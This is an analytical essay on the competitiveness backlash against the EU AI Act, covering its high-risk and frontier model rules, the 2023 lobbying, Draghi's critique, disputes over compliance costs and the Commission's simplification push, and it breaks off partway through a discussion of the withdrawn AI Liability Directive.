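# The competitiveness backlash against the EU AI Act and its effect on frontier model rules

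## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems and of frontier models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Critics in business and politics soon attacked it as a burden on European competitiveness, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act has two largely separate parts. One governs AI systems according to what people use them for, such as sorting job applications. The other governs general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, according to what they can do. A complaint about one part may not apply to the other, so the backlash could have weakened the Act without weakening its rules on the most capable models.

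The stated purpose of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is to improve the EU's internal market and support innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions.

### High-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems come just below. Most systems are at the bottom, where the Act imposes few or no duties.

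Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety part of a product, that existing EU safety law requires an outside body to check before sale. The software in a surgical robot is one example. A system is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, examining asylum claims or helping judges to research the law. Classification does not depend on how powerful the software is, so a small machine-learning model that ranks loan applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that drafts holiday itineraries is not.

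A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning and still register the system.

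The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and representative data, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The provider must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and supply instructions. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system and a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares conformity with EU law. The system must undergo a conformity assessment before it is sold. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries this out alone. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards, and regulated products go through the checks that their own safety laws prescribe.

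The Act leaves most of the detail of what counts as an "appropriate level of accuracy" to harmonised standards. The European standards organisations draft these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a published standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers who don't follow the standard must show compliance some other way. This arrangement works badly when standards are late, as they were. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, cites the delay as one reason the compliance burden proved heavier than expected.

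### General-purpose models and the top tier

Chapter V of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. This definition is imprecise, but Steptoe, a law firm, reports a rule of thumb from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

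The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four ordinary duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs of rights holders. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who openly release a model and its weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The four duties concern disclosure and record-keeping, and don't require a developer to look for dangers in the model or reduce them.

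That obligation comes from Article 55, which applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk and which allows no open-source exception. It adds four duties, and together they make up the frontier model rules:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing the model, selling it or using it;
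- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

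Article 55 does not name a particular test, set a ceiling on acceptable risk, or require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. It defines the developer's duties mostly with terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", so how strict those duties are depends largely on other documents.

A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Steptoe explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the AI Office's indicator for general-purpose models. Both the threshold and the method of counting compute towards it have since been disputed. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, regardless of its compute, either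 on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or of learning that its model will meet it. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission well before the model exists. With the notification, the developer may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the tier if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. A developer whose model the Commission has designated by decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date.

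### What a code of practice does in law

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify how much documentation or testing is enough, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply this detail. The AI Office organises the drafting and may invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from outside experts and civil society. The code for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025.

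Signing a code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign. A developer who signs may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while one who does not must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a standard would, but the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission may also formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. If no adequate code was ready twelve months after the Act entered into force, the Commission could write common rules itself.

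The stopgap for high-risk systems is harder to use. The Commission may issue "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but only if the standards organisations have refused the job, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and no usable standard is due within a reasonable time. So when standards ran late, most providers of high-risk systems had no document to work from, while developers of frontier models did. Missing standards are therefore a much stronger argument for delaying the high-risk rules than the rules for models.

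### The original timetable

The Act's provisions start to apply in stages. The dates below are as they stood in 2024. They come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act's own transitional rules, and *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
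| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, including the frontier model rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk duties; the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; deadline for models on the market before August 2025 |

The duties on model developers applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. General penalties began in August 2025, but KAN notes an exception for Article 101, which covers fines for model developers. The chapter containing the Commission's investigative powers also took effect later. After the 2026 amendment, the European Commission's revised timeline ends in August 2028.

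### Who makes, changes and enforces the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can amend them and must both adopt the same text. To agree on one, their negotiators usually meet with the Commission in private sessions called trilogues. The public can read the initial positions and the final compromise but sees little of the bargaining. The full Parliament and the Council then vote on the compromise, and they seldom reopen it.

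The AI Act followed this procedure. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to europeansources.info, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it in March 2024 and the Council in May. Amending the Act requires the same procedure.

The Commission can change some technical details of the Act on its own through a delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This power covers the compute threshold in Article 51, the criteria for designating models, and the list of high-risk uses. It does not cover Article 55, so the Commission can use it to change which models fall in the top tier but not the duties that apply to that tier.

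National authorities enforce the rules for high-risk systems, while the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces those for models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access (including to its source code), and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Model developers that breach the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to large companies that breach the high-risk duties. The Commission's general power to request compliance measures refers to Articles 53 and 54 (the latter on EU representatives for foreign developers) but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the frontier model rules. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", though it can fine a breach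 of Article 55 without that step.

### Overreach, and four ways to weaken an obligation

A rule overreaches if it covers more, or costs more, than the risk it addresses justifies. These are separate complaints, and evidence for one does little to support the other. EU legislators came to accept a version of this criticism for high-risk systems, writing in the amending law that the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk label further than the Act's approach justified. Critics of the frontier model rules need a different argument, for instance that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers models that pose no special dangers. The burden on small firms is a weaker argument against these rules, since few small firms pay for training runs of that size.

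When the competitiveness objection succeeds, an obligation can weaken in four ways: its text is cut, it covers fewer models, it takes effect later, or nobody enforces it.

Weakening the Act by changing its text is the easiest kind of weakening to observe. Parliament and the Council would have to delete or soften a duty, such as incident reporting, and anyone could compare the old and new versions.

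If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the wording of Article 55 would stay the same, but every model between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption, and most would probably leave the tier. This would not necessarily weaken the rules, because training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some well behind the leaders. The effect depends on whether the models that drop out could still do large-scale harm.

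Delaying the Act's rules affects frontier models and high-risk systems differently. Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, so a delay only postpones their obligations. A high-risk system already on sale before the cut-off date, originally August 2026, is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. If legislators postpone that cut-off along with the start date, many systems sold in the meantime will be exempt on the same terms.

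Weak enforcement requires no legal act. The AI Office may lack staff, never ask for documents, or accept thin evidence of compliance. A lenient code of practice also counts as weak enforcement, because it shapes what the office will accept. Of the four, weak enforcement is the hardest to establish from outside. A year without fines could mean that developers comply or that nobody is checking. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it makes any formal request, and those articles don't require it to announce the dialogue.

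## The competitiveness case against the Act, from 2023 to the Draghi report

In November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on the most capable models out of it, arguing that such rules would hold European developers back. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no chapter on models, but in June 2023 Parliament had moved to add obligations for companies that develop foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, complained much more broadly about European regulation and used the compute threshold for frontier models as his example.

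### Three governments against binding rules

Spain, which then chaired the Council and negotiated on its behalf, had proposed a compromise in October 2023. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies co-signed, describes the plan. All foundation models would have to meet basic transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by their training compute, would face further duties, including tests by vetted outsiders who try to make the model misbehave. General-purpose systems with very many users would form a separate tier.

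The signatories did not object to tiers, but they rejected compute as the dividing line. They argued that compute indicates a model's size but not how dangerous it is, and that any fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy for developers to get round. They wanted to divide models by openness instead. Every developer would document its model and test it internally. A developer that also published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. One that kept its model closed would need regular outside testing, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and independent audits after release. Much of this resembles what Article 55 later required, but the extra duties would have applied to closed models of any size and to no open model, however capable.

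France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal paper for the negotiations, would have left much less in place. The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have had to produce a model card, a document that explains how a model works and what it can and can't do. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer's breaches to it.

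The body would have had no power to impose penalties. The EU could have set up sanctions only after an observation period and a further impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem. A developer that ignored its code in 2024 would have risked little beyond bad publicity for some years.

The governments also opposed a two-tier approach, in one sentence and without giving a reason. This is odd for a paper about competitiveness. Verdict reports that Parliament had at first wanted its codes of conduct to bind only the major developers, most of them American. That would have spared European start-ups. France, Germany and Italy instead chose lighter rules for everyone, which would have helped OpenAI and Google at least as much as any company in Paris or Heidelberg.

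Parliament's negotiators wanted rules on foundation models in the law itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* describes the three countries' paper as a U-turn that made a graduated compromise less likely. Reuters, in a story the Inquirer published as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), expected the pact to speed up the negotiations.

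In 2023, before the AI Act became law, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*. The paper noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) came from the EU.

### How much Mistral and Aleph Alpha mattered

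Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups with a direct interest in the outcome, pressured their national governments, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. President Macron was known to listen to O. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, concluded that the two companies made the decisive difference after the large American developers had spent months lobbying the Commission and the member states.

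The evidence for this is mostly access and timing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry; the group's 2024 article gives 78%. Both shares are high, but meetings at the Commission don't explain what ministers in Paris and Berlin decided. The governments' paper also omits the outside testing and audits of closed models called for in a statement Aleph Alpha had signed. The governments may have needed little persuading, since they wrote that they wanted European players to emerge in the global race. Lobbying probably influenced which part of the Act they attacked, but it is harder to show that they would have accepted binding rules without it.

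### What the December compromise kept

The negotiators reached a deal in a 36-hour session in December 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The deal created the systemic-risk tier.

| | Spanish plan, October 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Transparency, documentation, internal testing | Model cards under a code of conduct | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
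| Most capable models | Further duties, including tests by vetted outsiders | No separate tier | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| How to identify them | Training compute | Not applicable | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision |

The three governments lost on the main points. The Act has two tiers with binding duties and keeps codes only as a way to show compliance. But it dropped parts of the Spanish plan. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't require an outsider to do it, and user numbers became one of several criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model itself.

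Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups complained in March 2024 that corporate influence had left general-purpose AI largely exempt from the rules. This fairly describes the rules for models below the threshold, but not for those above it. The 2023 campaign limited the heavy duties to a small group of models, but it failed to stop those duties from becoming binding.

### Draghi's complaint about the threshold

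Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the Commission's request. It appeared in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. The report covers the whole European economy, from electricity prices to battle tanks, and the passage on the AI Act in its summary volume is a few lines long.

Draghi writes that the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation, and he counts around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He says many EU laws take a precautionary approach and dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks. His example is the AI Act's frontier tier, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of compute, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

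The best-known critique of European regulation was therefore aimed, in its one AI example, at the most capable models, and the high-risk systems that later dominated the debate don't appear in the passage. (When Draghi returned to the Act in a speech in September 2025, he asked for a pause to the high-risk rules.)

The example doesn't fit the complaint well. Article 55 leaves the choice of tests and safeguards largely open, so it dictates fewer specific practices than most product safety law. The EU set the threshold to catch state-of-the-art models, so the fact that they exceed it is not a defect in itself. It would be a valid objection that ordinary models will also exceed the threshold as training runs grow, but Draghi doesn't argue this in the passage. The 270 regulators have little bearing on the tier because the AI Office alone supervises it.

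His wider argument is that regulation explains part of Europe's weakness in technology. Complying with EU digital law is expensive, he argues, and large companies, which are often not European, can afford it while young European ones can't. Some of these young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all. Each step in this argument needs its own evidence, which can be quite different for high-risk systems and frontier models.

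### What compliance costs

Most of the figures in circulation come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the cost of the planned high-risk rules. The researchers worked for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, under contract to the Commission.

They based their estimate on an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. They considered five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. For each, they listed the tasks a firm would have to do, estimated the minutes each task would take, and priced that time at €32 an hour. The labour came to about 343 hours, or €10,977. Security testing, extra data and a fifth of a staff post raised the total to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost.

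To scale this up to the EU they needed three more numbers. Market forecasts put European AI investment in 2025 at between €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion. Renda and colleagues assumed that by then firms would avoid about 36% of the cost, because they would be doing some of the work anyway and would have learned to do the rest faster. They also assumed that 10% of AI products would be high-risk. With the higher forecast, this gives:

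€66.3 billion × 17.22% × (1 − 0.364) × 10% ≈ €726 million a year

The lower forecast is €347 million, excluding certification, which costs €16,800 to €23,000 for each product that an outside body has to examine. A firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The study excludes outside lawyers' fees, which companies told the researchers were an important cost. The researchers call the whole exercise tentative, and everything else depends on the assumed 10% share.

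A far larger estimate, by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reached the headlines. Mueller, an analyst there, presented it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He wrote that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and cut AI investment by almost 20%. A small firm with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

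CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its work. It pointed out that he had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and had made no allowance for work that firms already do. CEPS was defending its own study, but its explanation can be checked by adding up the study's yearly figures. The highest figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025, before either correction, add up to €31.3 billion. With both corrections, the total for those years is between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion. Mueller's total is about thirteen times the upper end of that range.

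Mueller replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his figure took the cost of quality management systems into account. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI already have such systems and that counting them would be "misleading". These costs can't explain the gap, since the €31.3 billion sum doesn't include them. Mueller's stronger point was that the debate depends on what fraction of AI counts as high-risk. But even if the true share were 20%, the corrected five-year cost would double to between €2.1 billion and €4.8 billion, still far below his estimate.

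The €400,000 figure holds up better. CEPS thinks Mueller added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance. A start-up with no such system could face roughly that total in its first year, at the top of the range. A company that already has a system, or that spreads the cost over several products, would pay much less per product.

The rebuttal had little effect on how people used the numbers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Removing Regulatory Burden for a More Competitive and Resilient Europe* (2025) puts the annual cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion, citing the 2021 study. That figure is the study's upper estimate for the whole world, more than four times its upper estimate for the EU. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats the €3.3 billion and has the older €31 billion total in its headline. DIGITALEUROPE also puts the cost of two EU cybersecurity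 laws at €60.2 billion a year, so by the industry's own figures the AI Act would be a small part of the digital regulatory burden.

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the technical standards for high-risk systems. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost over €200,000, and legal technology companies put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000. These sums are well above the €29,277 in the 2021 study, partly because they include company-wide and certification costs as well as the cost of meeting the five requirements for one product.

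The interviews are useful because the companies described their own situations, but 23 organisations can't represent the European market. The figures were also forecasts, since the standards didn't exist yet, and companies that dislike a rule have reason to predict high costs. Kilian himself runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) used the interviews to support a cost figure of €600,000, which it gives alongside an older figure of €319,000 taken from the Commission's impact assessment. It lists €100,000 for staff, €200,000 for certification, and the managers' time. The first two amounts come from different companies and add up to €300,000. For these items alone to reach €600,000, a fifth of the managers' time would have to be worth €300,000 a year, which is hard to believe for a start-up with fewer than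 20 employees.

Other estimates don't isolate the AI Act. *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), from the American trade group CCIA, puts the average cost of EU digital regulation as a whole at $430 million a year for a single large US company. A study for the European Parliament also covers the combined impact of the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and several other digital laws. The combined burden may well be the better thing to measure, since a company has to comply with all of these laws at once, but it gives little guidance on which law to change.

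None of these figures covers the cost of the frontier model rules. Renda and colleagues finished their manuscript in April 2021, more than two years before the negotiators created the tier, and Kilian and colleagues asked about high-risk standards. When Draghi used the compute threshold as his example of harmful regulation, the cost estimates in the public debate did not cover it.

Draghi expected that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. As an illustration, a developer that spent $10 million a year on evaluations, incident reporting and security for the AI Office would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar run. Delay could matter more than money, for instance if a developer held back a European release until it had finished its risk assessment, and a study of staff hours would not measure that delay.

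### Who bears the costs

For high-risk systems, the claim that small firms suffer most is well supported. A quality management system costs much the same to design whether the company sells one product or fifty. Renda and colleagues warned that this one-off expense could act as a barrier to entry in lightly regulated industries. Most of the small and medium-sized high-risk providers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought the requirements disproportionately hurt their ability to grow. Experience with regulation also mattered. Established healthcare companies already had procedures under medical device law and were more confident, while an education start-up had no such procedures to build on. Some of the healthcare companies thought regulation might increase customers' trust.

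The frontier tier, by contrast, excludes nearly all small firms through its compute threshold. Developers below the threshold benefit from it, because only their largest competitors carry the extra duties, though Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories had objected to such a threshold in 2023.

Very few European companies were above the line, probably one or close to one. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes Mistral as the EU's leading provider of general-purpose models, and Mistral is the obvious candidate. The Commission had not published a list of models in the tier when Draghi wrote, because its duty to keep one began only in August 2025. The extra duties could be a real handicap for Mistral, which had far less money than OpenAI or Google to meet them. But one company's competitiveness is a much narrower concern than that of the millions of small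 businesses in Draghi's report.

European firms could still be harmed as customers. If American developers passed on their compliance costs or released models late in Europe, every company that builds on those models would suffer. In its 2023 statement, DIGITALEUROPE stressed that Europe needs companies that innovate by using foundation models. Its later brief describes a large European carmaker whose employees build hundreds of small applications a week on a generative AI platform. The carmaker feared that adding company data or adjusting prompts would make it the provider of a new model each time, and that it would have to write documentation for each one. This complaint is about where the ordinary model duties begin, so a clearer definition of "provider" would address it without a change to Article 55.

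### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

Europe's position in AI was weak. According to Draghi's figures, EU companies received 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, against 61% for American companies and 17% for Chinese ones. He gives regulation a fairly modest part in his explanation and sees a static industrial structure as the root of Europe's weakness in digital technology. Carmakers have led European research spending for two decades, while in the United States the lead passed from cars and pharmaceuticals to software and then to digital companies. In 2021 EU companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones.

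Only 5% of the world's venture capital is raised in the EU, which many people blame on Europe's small capital market. Draghi thinks the capital market is small partly because the single market is fragmented. Start-ups have weaker growth prospects across 27 national markets, he argues, so they ask for less money. Of 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Public research money is also fragmented, with only a tenth of it spent at EU level.

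Training a model also takes a great deal of energy and computing power. Draghi reports that European companies pay two to three times American prices for electricity, and he warns that smaller EU companies may struggle to compete for AI chips. He adds in the report's second volume that around 60% of European companies called energy prices a major obstacle to investment in 2023, a share more than 20 percentage points higher than among American companies.

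Where Draghi does discuss regulation, he lists five kinds of barrier: patent procedures that differ between countries, precautionary tech laws, inconsistent national requirements, limits on storing and processing data, and divergent procurement rules. The AI Act illustrates one of the five. Several of the others concern mismatched national rules, and a single EU regulation may be better in that respect than 27 separate AI laws. Guinea and Sharma (2025), writing for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, criticise him from the opposite side. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* argues that he exposed both overregulation and a weak digital sector but failed to connect them. This is slightly unfair, since he does assert a connection, though he doesn't measure it.

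Draghi's own figures give some reason to doubt that the AI Act contributed much. The unicorns left between 2008 and 2021, and the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021. The funding shares come from a report published before any of the Act's duties applied. Investors may have anticipated the law, but that can explain at most the last few years of a gap that he traces back two decades. In quantum computing, a rough comparison, the EU has no counterpart to the AI Act, yet EU companies attract only 5% of global private funding, about the same share as in AI. Whatever limits funding for European quantum companies probably limits it for AI companies too.

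Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, reaches a similar conclusion about digital regulation in general. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that American technology companies rose because of more basic features of the US legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to reproduce, rather than because of lax regulation. The United States and the EU differ in so many respects that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one law. Her comparison does show that Europe could lag badly without regulation being the main reason, but it leaves open whether lighter rules would help a little.

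Data protection provides the best evidence that they would. DIGITALEUROPE cites Draghi for the estimate that fragmented application of the GDPR cost small tech firms 15% of their profits. It also describes a healthcare company that records and transcribes doctor-patient consultations. The company can't easily train its model on real transcripts because it would need each patient's explicit consent. The AI Act doesn't class the tool as high-risk, so easing the Act wouldn't help the company.

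Critics also argue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that Europe's fixation on rules may deter investment and talent, effects that compliance budgets don't record. Uncertainty could be one cause, and there was plenty of it around the rules for high-risk systems. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and unclear coordination between those authorities and the EU. Founders may also react to Europe's general reputation without reading Article 55, in which case even a rule that costs little to comply with could do harm. The argument is plausible but very hard to test. It also supports changing the rules that investors find most confusing, which in 2024 and 2025 were mainly those for high-risk systems.

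## The Commission's turn to simplification and American pressure

Draghi's complaint about regulation became EU policy in under five months. In November 2024 the national leaders asked the Commission to cut red tape, and in January 2025 the Commission made competitiveness central to its new five-year term. From February the Trump administration also pressed for lighter rules, for its own reasons. The two campaigns overlapped but had different targets, and the American one was aimed more directly at the rules on frontier models.

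### From Draghi's report to burden targets

Draghi presented his findings to the EU's heads of government at a summit in Budapest in November 2024, according to IEU Monitoring. The leaders then adopted a declaration calling for a "simplification revolution". They wanted proposals in the first half of 2025 to cut reporting requirements by at least 25%, according to the text in Press Club Brussels' *Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal*. They also asked the Commission to assess how each new proposal would affect red tape and competitiveness.

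The Commission replied with the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year work plan published on 29 January 2025. In it, the Commission aims to cut reporting requirements by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones, then extend these targets to all administrative burdens.

At this point, the AI Act was not an obvious candidate for cuts. The European Commission's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) criticises the "high regulatory burden" in general terms, but lists the AI Act among the laws that give digital companies "a stable and secure framework". In May 2026, the Commission's website still listed the Act as an achievement in much the same words. For AI, the Commission mostly planned to build infrastructure. This included "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and much larger "gigafactories" for training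 very large models. It also wanted more companies to use AI, since only 13% did. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 expanded these plans. If the gigafactories work as intended, European developers will use them to train models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and the frontier model rules will then bind more European developers than they do now.

The burden targets gave the Commission little reason to touch the frontier model rules. Some of these rules require reporting, such as incident reports and the notification of new models. But they apply to only a handful of companies, almost none of them small, so abolishing them would hardly help meet either target. The high-risk rules apply to far more companies, many of them small, so an official looking to reduce burdens under the AI Act would start with those.

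The programme also went well beyond technology. The Commission bundled its changes into "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. By June 2026 the Council of the EU had reached a deal with Parliament on chemicals and settled its own position on industrial emissions. A package for the AI Act came in November 2025.

### Three speeches in Paris

Governments and technology companies met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began in Britain as a conference on AI safety. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that J.D. Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and, according to CIO Dive, hoped a "deregulatory flavor" would spread through the conference. The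 United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

It is less clear how far Vance was attacking the AI Act. Nover lists it with the Digital Services Act among the EU rules that Vance criticised. Vance's concrete example came from the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content. In remarks quoted by CBS News, he contrasted protecting children from predators with stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation. That objection to content moderation has no bearing on whether OpenAI should test a model for dangerous capabilities. His warning about the AI sector was general enough to cover the AI Act, but it didn't single out the frontier tier.

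*Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit with India's prime minister, was already moving in Vance's direction and said that Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for the whole EU in place of 27 national ones. But she also promised simplification, saying, "We have to cut red tape and we will" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). She had called for the same thing in Budapest three months earlier, so the promise was not a concession to Vance.

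### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation.

Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of discrimination in hiring. Suppose an applicant thinks that a company's software rejected her because of her ethnicity. In an ordinary fault-based claim, she has to prove that the company did something wrong, that she suffered damage, and that the company's wrongdoing caused the damage. This is difficult because most of the evidence is inside the company's software, where she can't see it.

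Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, describes the two remedies. Even before suing, the applicant could have asked a court to order the release of technical documentation if she showed that her claim was plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and taken trade secrets into account. Once she had proved the other elements of her case, the court would have presumed that the company's fault caused the damage unless the company rebutted this. For systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

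The proposal had serious gaps. It left the definition of fault to national law and excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" where the software only made a recommendation. If a recruiter glanced at the software's ranking and followed it, the applicant's case might therefore have fallen outside the directive. Frattone thinks the courts could have closed this gap, because the EU's top court had already ruled that a credit score was itself a decision when a lender relied on it heavily.

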